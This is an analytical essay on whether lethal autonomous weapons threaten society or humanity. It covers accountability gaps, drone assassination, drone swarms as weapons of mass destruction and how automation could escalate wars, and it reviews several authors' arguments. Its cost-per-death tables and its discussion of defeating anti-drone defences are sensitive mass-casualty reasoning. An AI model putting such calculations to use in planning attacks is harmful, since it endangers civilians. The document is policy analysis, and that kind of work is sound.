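### Killings that nobody answers for

People can hold this view and still find the weapons intolerable. One of the harms they take most seriously is that a machine could kill someone unlawfully with no one a court could fairly punish for it.

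Ganascia and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that nobody aims an autonomous weapon at a particular target, whereas soldiers have aimed their weapons for centuries. If an autonomous weapon kills a child holding a toy gun because she fits a rule it was given in advance, the programmer never chose her, and the commander may not have known that the rule would pick her out. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so both have a defence. Jones quotes a legal opinion that a court could convict a commander who deployed the weapon to commit a crime, but that it would be "legally challenging and arguably unfair" to blame an operator for a robot's unforeseeable actions.

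Bogosian sees no gap here, because blame would fall on the engineer or programmer just as it often falls on a commander whose bad procedures lead soldiers to kill innocent people by mistake. He is right that an army can still punish carelessness. But a reprimand for poor procedures is much less serious than a conviction for a war crime, and it depends on the army's willingness to find fault with itself.

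Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that automation also leaves fewer people who can report what happened in a battle, and fewer staff who need to know about a secret programme. Officials could hide war crimes more easily, and might also overestimate weapons whose failures nobody saw. Human approval does not restore accountability if it is a formality. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the person approving an attack increasingly just presses a "go" button with little insight into it. That person can be blamed for the attack but may not have made a real decision about it.

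Automated killing damages the law of war, which restrains armies partly because individuals fear punishment, but the direct death toll could be small.

### Cheap and deniable assassination

The 2015 letter called autonomous weapons "ideal" for assassinations and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group. A human assassin has to get near the victim and then escape, or risk capture and interrogation. A machine can do the dangerous part instead, and it can't be interrogated if it is captured.

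The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020 comes close to this. Maas and colleagues describe how an operator more than 1,000 miles away shot him with a remotely controlled machine gun, while AI software corrected for a delay of more than a second and a half. Because a person controlled the gun, a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered it. The killing wasn't very deniable either, since Iran quickly blamed Israel. The gun's main advantage was that no gunman had to get away afterwards.

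Ganascia and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons would pick out individuals or members of an ethnic group more precisely than existing drones. They added that people who wage dirty wars may not care much about precision anyway. Their doubts about precision are less convincing now. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey that found at least 14 models of loitering munition, besides the best-known ones, whose specifications suggest that they can autonomously follow or attack an individual. Specifications are partly advertising, so this doesn't prove that the models work. The point about dirty wars still holds, because a militia can massacre a village without facial recognition.

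People disagree about how much cheaper automation would make killing. Under Bogosian's post, a commenter warned that insect-sized drones could become by far the cheapest form of terrorism. Bogosian replied that a bullet already kills someone for a quarter of a dollar. The commenter answered that the main cost of killing with a bullet is the labour, which an autonomous weapon reduces. The commenter's argument is stronger, because willing and competent killers are scarcer than bullets. Bogosian also expected counterterrorist agencies to use small surveillance drones to find the workshops where terrorists build theirs. That might work against amateurs, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service that builds its drones in its own country.

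A hundred extra assassinations a year would not noticeably change the world's death rate, but they could change who dares to run for office or investigate a government.

### Easier wars and closed laboratories

Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the fullest statement of the societal harms in a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They expect many weapons to fall short of this, but they want to show that serious harm follows even if none do. Their argument doesn't need superhuman AI either, so they present the danger as nearer, and less dependent on guesses about technology, than the danger from artificial general intelligence.

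Replacing soldiers with machines reduces the number of deaths that leaders have to justify at home, which gives them less reason to avoid using force. When a strong country attacks a weak one, fewer of the attacker's people die and fewer of its voters object. The weaker side can no longer deter the attacker by killing its troops, and may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians instead. Small clashes between equally strong countries also become easier to start, and any of them could grow into a larger war. More capable weapons make the problem worse because they replace more soldiers.

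This position paper bases its argument on incentives and earlier research, not a new study of wars. Bogosian replies that governments also dislike losing expensive machines, and he thinks total casualties could rise or fall.

The harm to research also grows with the weapons' success. If armies come to depend on machine learning, governments will treat it as a defence technology and try to restrict who may study it, publish on it or buy the hardware. Simmons-Edler and colleagues predict that these restrictions won't stop the weapons from spreading. One of their examples is the V-BAT, a drone capable of autonomous swarming, whose onboard computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second. The American export controls of 2023 started at 4,800 trillion. A limit low enough to stop the drone would also cover chips used in ordinary civilian products.

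Restrictions on people can also backfire. Early in the Cold War the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who became the father of China's rocket programme. By 2024 the United States had barred some Chinese researchers from entering the country and blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for their work on AI weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more countries to draw universities into weapons work, and they expect public research money to shift towards subjects with military uses.

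Bogosian doubts that military secrecy would spread to the rest of AI. He says that keeping warship designs secret doesn't make cruise liners less safe. The comparison is weak because cruise lines don't need warship designs, while delivery robots and weapons can use the same vision software. Some people would also welcome tighter control of AI research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, for wanting strict limits, but those researchers want them because of the dangers they see in AI itself, and whether closed laboratories harm society depends partly on how dangerous open ones are.

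Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally ban weapons that decide to kill without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. They think it is probably too late for a full ban on autonomous weapons, so they mainly propose that machines fight only alongside a meaningful number of human soldiers. They say manufacturers shouldn't build weapons for battlefields without friendly troops, and armies shouldn't field units made up entirely of machines. They also want governments to agree on levels of autonomy, disclose what they deploy, and give journalists and independent watchdogs access. They think universities should examine military funding as carefully as industry funding.

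The main proposal is uncomfortable because it keeps soldiers in danger so that their government will hesitate to go to war. Bogosian, who served in the artillery, calls this kind of reasoning "a little bit gross" and notes that it would also count against body armour and medics. But he accepts that arguments from consequences are valid, so his objection depends on whether safer armies fight more often.

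Simmons-Edler and colleagues also concede that other countries might need fully autonomous weapons if an aggressive power's autonomous forces became impossible to counter with conventional armies, human-controlled machines or nuclear deterrence. They call this scenario far from guaranteed, but it fits poorly with the label "societal disruption", because a power that nuclear weapons couldn't deter might be able to conquer the world. The paper supports the claim that automated killing threatens society, but it doesn't argue that human extinction is impossible.

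### Who holds the view, and what they want done

Bogosian is the most favourable to the weapons. He calls a ban a "foolhardy dream" and thinks military use would be good for AI safety, because buyers of lethal machines demand more reliability than anyone else. He disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, and said this hadn't affected his opinions.

Maas and colleagues agree with him about scale but do not share his enthusiasm. They call autonomous weapons a real concern and accept that swarms could in principle inflict mass casualties on cities, but they expect the effects in most circumstances to be disruptive rather than globally catastrophic. They want further research on genocide and mass repression inside a country, which they treat as exceptions. They see much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons.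 Some of their evidence on supply comes from drone sales and forecasts from 2019 and 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so their "near term" judgment needs updating even if it was right at the time.

Others hold this view because they are worried about a bigger threat, like the critics who thought *Slaughterbots* was a distraction from superintelligence. Their claim is about priorities, and someone could make it while expecting drones to kill a great many people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that fear of superintelligence has drawn attention away from weapons that armies are already deploying. Neither complaint is about how many people those weapons could kill.

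Ganascia and colleagues are sceptical of the campaign for a ban. They consider "killer robot" a manipulative term, and they don't accept that a tiny chance of disaster justifies one. They also find two of the letter's warnings hard to reconcile, because weapons that only major powers can afford to develop shouldn't soon become as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs. But they also note that civilian technology companies are often ahead of the arms industry, which partly answers this objection. Their claim that states were not "racing ahead" to deploy offensive autonomous weapons would be hard to defend after the Pentagon's 2026 plans.

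Many campaigners share the view about survival, or at least don't dispute it, and still want a ban. If it is wrong for an algorithm to decide that a person should die, a single such death is reason enough to object. Jones argues along these lines, and adds that machines lack the judgment to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the law requires. Her ten reasons include mass destruction but not extinction. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a reply to the Future of Life Institute's 2020 essay, argues that a moral dilemma in designing a weapon is no reason to abandon it. On this view, critics have to show that designers would resolve the dilemma in ways that make the weapon less ethical than the alternatives. That is a fair demand of critics who argue from consequences, but it doesn't answer those who believe machines should never make the decision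 to kill.

Recent statements from this camp still rest on law and rights. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the Geneva outcome of November 2026 a missed opportunity without claiming a risk of extinction. In February 2026 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published Jones's list, responded to an ultimatum from the Department of War (the Pentagon). He wrote that "safety and basic rights" shouldn't depend on a company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to put popular red lines into law. Campaigners have some public support. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an Ipsos survey from 2020–2021 in which about 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons.

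People who agree that the harm is societal can therefore still disagree about policy. In slides for the conference, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues explain why they settled for limits rather than a ban. They argue that the weapons states agree to ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons aren't necessarily either of those things. A campaigner could agree that states are unlikely to accept a ban and still think it worth demanding one, if only to get stricter limits.

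### The weapon alone and the world that contains it

The weakest step in the argument is inferring how dangerous it is to have the weapons from what they can do on their own. Critics ask how armed forces' reliance on these weapons changes the probability of every kind of catastrophe. The fifth premise leaves that question out because it attributes the deaths from a nuclear war to nuclear weapons, even if automated weapons made the war more likely.

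The omitted part could be larger than everything the argument counts. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* maintains that the added risk of a major war far outweighs any lives saved by replacing soldiers with machines. A small added risk would be enough to cancel the gain. Suppose autonomous weapons spare 10,000 soldiers a year but add one in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected deaths from the extra risk are also 10,000 a year. Nobody can measure so small a change, and autonomous weapons might even lower the probability. Bogosian argues that a clash between machines is easier to settle, because a government can accept money for lost equipment but not for dead soldiers.

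A commenter on his post argued the opposite by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs drove prices down by about a tenth within minutes before prices recovered. In the commenter's military version, American and Chinese weapons start a war by mistake and stop almost at once, with 100 million people dead. Bogosian answered that this would require automation up to the command of a whole theatre of war, which wasn't going to happen soon. That reply was reasonable in 2017 but is less reassuring now that the Pentagon has announced AI agents for battle management, even if humans still make the decisions.

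Defenders can respond that the remedy for nuclear war is nuclear arms control, whatever starts the war. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that when states risk fewer soldiers, small conflicts between major powers become more likely and could escalate. Defenders who already accept this as a harm to society have also accepted a possible route to a global catastrophe, unless they can show why the small conflicts would stay small.

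## The case that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that some autonomous weapons belong in the same class as nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Each weapon kills only one person or a few, and people who expect automated killing to threaten society but not human survival rely heavily on this limit. Aguirre accepts the limit but doesn't find it reassuring, because a government could buy the weapons by the hundred thousand.

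His argument here is about deaths that the drones cause directly, without escalation to nuclear war. The possible death toll depends on what a drone costs, how many get past defenses, and how fast factories can make them.

### One decision, many deaths

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person's decision directly kill a great many people, with very little support. Guns, tanks and aircraft don't fit this definition. Jones notes that firing more guns takes more soldiers, while a swarm can grow without more people. Aguirre applies his definition to only some of the weapons that attack people, and small armed drones are his clearest case.

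Stuart Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark had already called this scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" in their answer to Paul Scharre, part of which appears in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). That is a little too strong, because autonomy removes the pilots, but someone still has to store, charge, transport and launch a few hundred thousand machines. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell said he had heard that a large military drone could need up to 15 people to run it. Small drones need far fewer, but the total for a huge swarm might not be "very little".

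Whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction depends on the definition. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) cites a count of 20 definitions within the United States government alone. Some list types of weapon, which doesn't help classify a new type. Others go by the number of deaths, which would make the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001 weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn, who studies unmanned weapons, relies on two properties: the ability to cause mass casualties and the inability to adequately distinguish civilians from soldiers. He concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms have both.

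Aguirre says almost the opposite about the second property. He thinks swarms are much better at choosing among targets than other weapons of mass destruction, and that governments will be more willing to use them because of this and because they leave buildings standing. The two views are partly compatible, since software might be good at recognising a uniform or a face but bad at judging whether a man in civilian clothes is a fighter. Kallenborn adds that even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes in a swarm of 10,000 drones, and that one drone's mistake can spread to all of them because they share information.

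The label has practical consequences. Treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and the moon without defining the term, so they would cover swarms if swarms qualified. Kallenborn also cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17% of respondents favoured American military involvement in Syria, but 63% favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. But classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would not establish whether they could kill a thousand people or a billion.

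### What a death would cost

Aguirre starts from a price of 100 dollars per drone, which he thinks plausible with near-future technology and mass production. He assumes that half of the drones kill someone, and then doubles the cost to cover delivery:

100 dollars ÷ 0.5 × 2 = 400 dollars per death

An attack that killed 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones and cost 40 million dollars.

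He stops there, but the same arithmetic extends to the thresholds for a global catastrophe. At 400 dollars per death, killing a million people would cost 400 million dollars, which many medium-sized countries could afford. Killing a tenth of humanity would cost about 330 billion dollars, and killing everyone about 3.3 trillion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world's military spending in 2024 at about 2.7 trillion dollars. Killing a million people would cost less than a six-thousandth of that, killing a tenth of humanity about an eighth, and killing everyone somewhat more than all of it.

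The two larger figures are lower bounds. The success rate of one half is a guess, and it fits a surprise attack on people in the open better than later attacks. After the first day, the remaining victims would be indoors, and the last ones would be in places that are hard to reach, so each further death would take more drones than the one before.

This problem matters less at the lowest threshold, a million deaths across several regions, which Maas and colleagues call a global catastrophe. Even if Aguirre's price were 50 times too low, killing a million people would cost 20 billion dollars, under 1% of one year's military spending. Money is therefore not the main barrier. An attacker would find it harder to make enough drones, get them past defences and bring them within range.

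Aguirre also compares swarms with nuclear weapons. He estimates that a 100-kiloton strike on a large city would kill about 200,000 people and that a warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so he considers swarms about as cost-effective and far cheaper to develop. Maas and colleagues cite a cost of 48.5 million dollars for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. If each warhead killed 200,000 people, that would be about 80 dollars per death, a fifth of Aguirre's figure for drones. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so", and that a state might still prefer them because drone parts are less tightly controlled than fissile material. The price of a missile also excludes the billions that a country without nuclear weapons would have to spend on developing them,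 so for such a country drones could well be the cheaper way to kill 100,000 people.

Kallenborn's estimate of scale is close to Aguirre's. In a passage that Maas and colleagues quote, he says that swarms are unlikely to match a hydrogen bomb but could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, each of which killed roughly 100,000 people. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, an introduction to one of his talks, is more cautious, comparing swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and "potentially low-yield nuclear weapons". Yet in an article for the Modern War Institute he wrote that autonomous swarms "can exceed any arbitrary threshold for mass casualties". That is true only in the sense that one can always add more drones. It would take about ten attacks on the scale of Hiroshima, in several regions, to reach a million deaths.

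### Factories that already make millions

Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could acquire enough drones to cause a global catastrophe. They cited a 2019 estimate by the defence-information company Janes that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But they noted that people were buying about five million consumer drones a year by 2020, and conceded that attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe "could come into range" if all those commercial supply chains switched to weapons.

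The war in Ukraine has made the forecast obsolete. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. Driscoll gave these round numbers while explaining why his army should buy more, and they cover many kinds of drone, including unarmed ones. The 2019 forecast also seems to have counted larger and more expensive aircraft, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But four million a year is 20,000 times the forecast's yearly rate for attack drones, and differences in definition alone can't explain a gap that large.

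If half of the drones succeeded, as Aguirre assumes, killing a million people would take two million drones. Ukraine made that many in about six months of 2025.

The same war allows a rough check on the success rate. Ukrainian and British estimates put Russian killed and wounded in 2025 at a little over 400,000. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay written for a national-security audience, attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drones, which would be about 320,000 of the Russian casualties that year. If Ukraine used all four million drones in the year it made them, it used 12 to 13 for each of those casualties. If a quarter of those casualties died, it used about 50 drones per death. At the essay's price of 500 dollars for a typical attack drone, each death cost about 25,000 dollars, some 60 times Aguirre's figure.

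The table shows what these rates would mean at each threshold. In the middle row, Aguirre's price and delivery cost are unchanged, but only one drone in a hundred succeeds. Every figure in the table except Aguirre's 400 dollars is calculated.

| Assumption | Cost per death | Drones for a million deaths | Cost of a million deaths | Cost of a tenth of humanity | Cost of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
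| Half of the drones succeed (Aguirre) | $400 | 2 million | $400 million | $330 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| One in a hundred succeeds | $20,000 | 100 million | $20 billion | $16 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Rough Ukrainian rate | $25,000 | 50 million | $25 billion | $21 trillion | $205 trillion |

At the Ukrainian rate, killing a million people would still cost less than 1% of the world's annual military spending. But it would take 50 million drones, which is more than twelve years of production at Ukraine's 2025 output, or about six years at twice that output. Killing a tenth of humanity would cost more than seven years of the world's military spending. So in the pessimistic row, a million deaths is affordable, but only for a state with a huge industry and several years to build the drones, and the higher thresholds are out of reach.

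The Ukrainian rate may not apply elsewhere, and it could be too high or too low. Russian soldiers are spread out, dug in and protected by jammers, and many of the drones were scouting or attacking vehicles. Unprotected civilians would be easier to kill, so the number of drones per death might be much lower than 50. On the other hand, trained pilots working close to the front chose most of those targets, and software might waste more drones than they did. The inputs are also weak. The estimate counts drones produced, not drones used, the figure for enemy losses comes from a belligerent, which isn't a neutral source, and the 80% figure comes from an essay rather than a casualty survey. The data support little more precision than a range of five to a hundred drones per death.

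On the assumptions above, Ukrainian drones killed about 80,000 people in 2025, close to the death toll in Aguirre's hypothetical attack, but this took a large force of pilots a whole year. According to the essay, people still pilot the deadliest small drones directly and at most leave the last part of the flight to software. By Aguirre's definition, these drones would be weapons of mass destruction only if software replaced the pilots.

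The essay argues that this is closer than it looks. Armies keep human pilots mainly to pick out targets among camouflage, decoys and friendly troops, and an attacker who didn't care whom he killed could do without them. This is plausible for a single drone, but it is much less certain that tens of thousands would work together unsupervised. In 2021 Russell thought a project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme could field mass swarms in under two years. He also said he knew of no public demonstration of 10,000 drones acting as one unit, and that the largest he could recall had about 250.

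### Scharre's objections and the cost of defence

Scharre thought that *Slaughterbots* depended on four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes from his article: that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defences, that governments would be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists would be able to launch large coordinated attacks. He called these assumptions "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He accepted that the technology existed, and in the opening carried by CNAS as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he granted that the film worked as propaganda.

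The first assumption looks more plausible now. Russell and his co-authors answered at the time that one small anti-personnel drone, the American Switchblade, was already in mass production. Manufacturers now produce such drones by the millions. Scharre could fairly reply that governments make these drones for battle and that none has announced a stockpile for killing civilians. But a government that has bought millions of drones for battle could use them against civilians without building a new factory.

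Scharre was right that the film understates defences. The students in it have almost no protection, but *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, which takes the opposite side from him, reports that jamming, guns, missiles, nets, microwave weapons and interceptor drones stop 75% of the drones made today from reaching their targets.

Aguirre's estimate already assumes that half of the drones fail. If three-quarters fail instead, the cost per death doubles to 800 dollars, and a million deaths cost 800 million dollars. At his price per drone, defences would have to stop more than 99% of the drones to push the cost of a million deaths above 1% of the world's yearly military spending. Defences can therefore save most of the people under attack and still leave a large attack affordable.

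The cost of each interception matters too. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about strategy, points out that it makes no sense to shoot down a thousand-dollar drone with a million-dollar missile. Turchin argues more generally that defences cost more than the weapons they stop and that new weapons soon make them obsolete, citing cybersecurity and ballistic missile defence. Both examples favour his conclusion, but small drones are much slower than ballistic missiles, and some of the tools that stop them in Ukraine, such as nets and interceptor drones, are cheap. If an interceptor costs about as much as the drone it destroys, the side with more factories wins, whether it is attacking or defending.

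Some defences also work against many drones at once. War on the Rocks lists electronic warfare, high-powered microwaves and cyberattacks, and suggests jamming the links between the drones so that they can no longer coordinate. Kallenborn distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", which don't communicate with each other and so are clumsier but have no links to jam. Aguirre's estimate depends only on numbers, so breaking up a swarm would help the defenders but might not save most of the people under attack.

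Jamming has been the most important defence against drones in Ukraine, but autonomy weakens it more than any other defence. Both armies have already begun to get around jamming by steering drones through long optical fibres. The remaining defences, destroying drones physically or blocking them with barriers, are hard to provide for a whole city. Guns and microwave weapons need a clear line of sight, and shooting over a residential district is itself dangerous. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher writing for Lawfare, adds that police can't carry secret military equipment in their cars, so cities need unclassified systems. He calls this "a hard research problem" and wants governments to pay for the work before they need the results.

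Even very good defences let some drones through. Kallenborn described a study by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School that modelled eight drones attacking an American destroyer with defences from a few years earlier. He recalled that about four got through. That happens to match Aguirre's success rate, and a destroyer has far better defences than any town. But this was a model with only eight drones, and ships' defences may have improved since.

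### Range, warning and shelter

A reply to Aguirre's essay, apparently by Bogosian, describes the physical limits of drone swarms. According to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, 100-dollar micro-drones could fly only about 100 metres. Consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a guess that allows for buildings in the way, drones would take half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. By then the first explosions would have alerted the neighbourhood, and phones would have alerted everyone else.

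Most people are also indoors or in vehicles, even at rush hour. Small drones run out of energy quickly, so an attack would be over within minutes, according to the reply. Releasing drones from many places at once would shorten the distances they have to fly but make the attack much harder to time. If such attacks became common, people would spend more time inside and put up light coverings over pavements, as civilians learn to do under bombardment.

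These are good objections to the idea that a swarm could empty a city, and they expose a weakness in Aguirre's cost estimate. His 100-dollar drone has almost no range, so the delivery cost he adds has to cover carrying it most of the way to its target. A drone with a useful range costs about 500 dollars, which would raise his estimate to 2,000 dollars per death. A million deaths would then cost two billion dollars, which is still a small sum for a large state.

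The ranges in the reply are out of date. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* mentions fibre-optic drones that reach 40 kilometres, and others that fly more than 40 miles beyond the front. Distance also protects people less if an attacker can bring the drones close before launching them. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked military airfields in what it called Operation Spiderweb. In *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asks what would stop other countries from doing the same, given that Ukraine managed it in a police state. But Ukraine used little more than a hundred drones. An attack of the size Aguirre describes would need over a thousand times as many, and each extra shipment would raise the risk of discovery.

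Turchin disagrees that shelter would protect people, arguing that they can't survive in their basements for more than a few days and that bunkers are rare and need air from outside. He and Bogosian can both be right, because they have different attacks in mind. Bogosian describes an attack that lasts for minutes, which people could survive behind almost any locked door. Turchin's drones operate for days or years, so they would have to recharge, withstand bad weather and keep working without repairs. He admits that their moving parts may break down. Drones that lasted this long could keep people under siege, and some would also die because no food or medical help reached them. There is much less evidence that drones can last this long than that they are cheap. A small drone carrying explosives in Ukraine usually flies for about 15 minutes.

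Scharre's last two assumptions were about terrorists. Russell thinks it naive to expect millions of small drones to remain with disciplined armies, and points to the 75 million Kalashnikovs in private hands. Kallenborn agrees about simple quadcopters but not about advanced swarms that combine different kinds of machine. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had about a billion dollars and still failed to make a working biological weapon. Russell answered that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already sell autonomous drones. His argument is the stronger one on whether terrorists could get drones, but a few hundred is far fewer than 200,000, which Bogosian calls an industrially significant order that "a nonstate actor" couldn't manage. Terrorists with drones are a serious danger to a crowd or a head of government,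 but only a state, or someone who takes over a state's arsenal, could plausibly kill a million people this way.

### Ten billion drones

In a deliberately simple 2018 model, Turchin estimates how many drones it would take to kill everyone. He rounds the world's population up to ten billion and allows one drone per person, at a price of 30 dollars taken from a shopping website, for a total of 300 billion dollars. The model assumes that every drone works and can be delivered to its victim anywhere, that nobody defends themselves, and that someone wants to do it. Even under these assumptions, Turchin considers the sum beyond any superpower's means and concludes that drones posed no global risk at the time.

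He then asks what might change within ten years. He assumes a superpower would spend at most 100 billion dollars on one weapon, about what its largest military projects already cost. That budget would buy ten billion drones at ten dollars each. To check whether the price could fall that far, he uses a standard manufacturing rule that each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. He calculates that a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would reduce the cost to a seventh, which works out to about 18% per doubling. Starting from a bulk price of a little under ten dollars, he arrives at about 1.30 dollars.

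The rule is reasonable, but Turchin applies it to a 20-dollar toy drone that can't recognise anyone or fly far, and the weapon he is pricing would have to do both. He also relied on a forecast that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021, whereas Maas and colleagues put actual sales in 2020 at about five million. The best current evidence comes from Ukraine and Russia, which make small attack drones by the million. These still cost around 500 dollars each, and a module that follows a target when the signal fails costs about as much again. At 1,000 dollars each, ten billion drones would cost ten trillion dollars, 100 times his limit. Prices may well fall further, but at the learning rate Turchin uses, reaching ten dollars would take more than 20 doublings of production, or more than a millionfold increase.

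Turchin sets demanding conditions for such a catastrophe. Drones would have to cost less than ten dollars, perhaps less than one, and have a range of over 1,000 kilometres, possibly with the help of larger carrier drones. They would also have to outnumber protected targets and find gaps in defences. He allows an extra billion drones for people in bunkers, ships and military bases, since killing each of them might take hundreds. A good robotic brain small enough for a drone would have to arrive at least several years before superintelligence. The world would also have to be in a cold war, a world war or widespread state collapse, because otherwise nobody would build such an arsenal.

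Turchin argues that drones could cause extinction without anyone intending it. During the Cold War, each side expected to lose most of its weapons in a first strike, so it built far more than it needed. He estimates that the Soviet arsenal was about 100 times the size needed to cause unacceptable damage to an undefended United States. A drone arms race could produce a similar excess, and a mistaken command or a hacker could then send the whole arsenal against everyone. This answers the objection that no government has a motive to kill all humans, but not the objection about reach. An arsenal built for a war between two powers would be stationed where they expected to fight, and an accident wouldn't carry it to every inhabited island.

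Turchin ends by putting the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1%. He doesn't derive this number from his model, which has no probabilities in it, and he doesn't say what period it covers. If the five conditions above were independent and each had a 40% chance of being met, all five would be met about 1% of the time. At 20% each, the chance would be about 0.03%. The conditions aren't independent, since an arms race would also make drones cheaper, and this raises the figure. But meeting all five would only make extinction possible. Someone would still have to launch the attack, and it would have to succeed everywhere, which lowers the figure. Given what has happened to prices since 2018, 40% looks high for a ten-dollar drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres. The 1% is better read as Turchin's way of saying that extinction is unlikely but shouldn't be ignored. He thinks swarms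 are much more likely to add to the deaths in a world war than to kill everyone on their own.

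## The case that automation makes a catastrophic war more likely

The United States and Russia already have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. Military automation could therefore contribute to a catastrophe of that size just by making a war between nuclear powers more likely, even if no drone swarm ever attacked a city.

Aguirre argues that small armed drones are weapons of mass destruction. But in a comment under *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he wrote that unless autonomous weapons can copy themselves, they would cause a global catastrophe "primarily through escalation to nuclear war", at least in the medium term. Maas and colleagues also worry more about AI's effect on nuclear war than about drone swarms. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* (2022)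 calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for several dangers, including great-power war and nuclear war. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, wants them to fund work on these dangers instead of a treaty banning killer robots. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors gave similar warnings in a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks from AI.

The argument requires that automation make clashes between great powers more frequent or harder to contain, and that some of those clashes become nuclear. Neither is certain. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and India launched air strikes deep inside Pakistan, but the fighting stopped without the use of nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes this as a rare case of conventional fighting between nuclear powers.

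### Cheaper force

Autonomous weapons make force easier to use, partly because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. Aguirre expects them also to kill fewer bystanders and to make it harder for the victim to identify the attacker. He points to American drone strikes as a precedent. The United States has shown little reluctance to use them in certain countries, and he thinks other governments may do the same once they have the technology.

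He also expects automation to change which militaries are strongest. The leading armed forces built their advantage through decades of training and equipment, and a weapon that improves as fast as software could cancel much of it. Governments can miscalculate more easily when they are unsure who is stronger, and a government that expects to lose its lead may prefer to fight before that happens.

Bogosian replies that states go to war over national interests, and that history doesn't show them becoming much more willing to fight as their weapons become more precise. He also sees a contradiction in claiming that these weapons will look safe to the governments using them and yet cause dangerous escalation. But governments can misjudge the risk. A leader may order a strike because it looks safe and then face retaliation.

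Past wars support a modest version of Aguirre's claim. According to figures Bogosian collected, the American-led coalition lost about 4,800 people in the Iraq War, while about 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians died. He notes that fear of casualties did little to prevent the quick invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan, but made the long campaigns against insurgents hard to sustain. Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied two centuries of wars and closely compared two American divisions in Iraq, and found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents. Bogosian suspects that democracies rely on armour anyway because they are reluctant to lose soldiers.

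All of this evidence comes from strong countries fighting weak ones. It gives good reason to expect longer and more frequent interventions if machines replace soldiers. It is much weaker evidence that the United States would attack China, since that war would endanger American civilians however few soldiers fought in it. Interventions that put few soldiers at risk are more likely to cause a great-power war by accident, for example if one power's machines attack a place where another has troops.

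### Machines that react to one another

Armed forces are automating to act faster, but this also leaves people less time to stop a clash. Suppose American and Chinese autonomous boats are watching each other during a crisis over Taiwan. A Chinese boat swerves to avoid debris, and an American boat classifies the movement as an attack and fires. Other Chinese boats return fire within a second, and the boats that share data with them join in. Dozens of boats sink before an officer on either side understands what is happening. Each government knows that the other's machines fired, but neither can quickly establish that the first shot was a mistake.

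Training can't prepare software for every situation, so a weapon's own commander may not know how it will behave. Aguirre points out that fighting other machines gives designers a reason to make weapons even less predictable. If an enemy learns that a boat always fires at anything within 500 metres, it can keep its own boats at 501 metres, or send a fishing boat inside the limit to provoke an attack. The designers can defeat such tricks by letting the boat improvise, but then its commander can't predict it either. An enemy could exploit a built-in reluctance to escalate in the same way, so a military might treat that reluctance as a weakness to remove.

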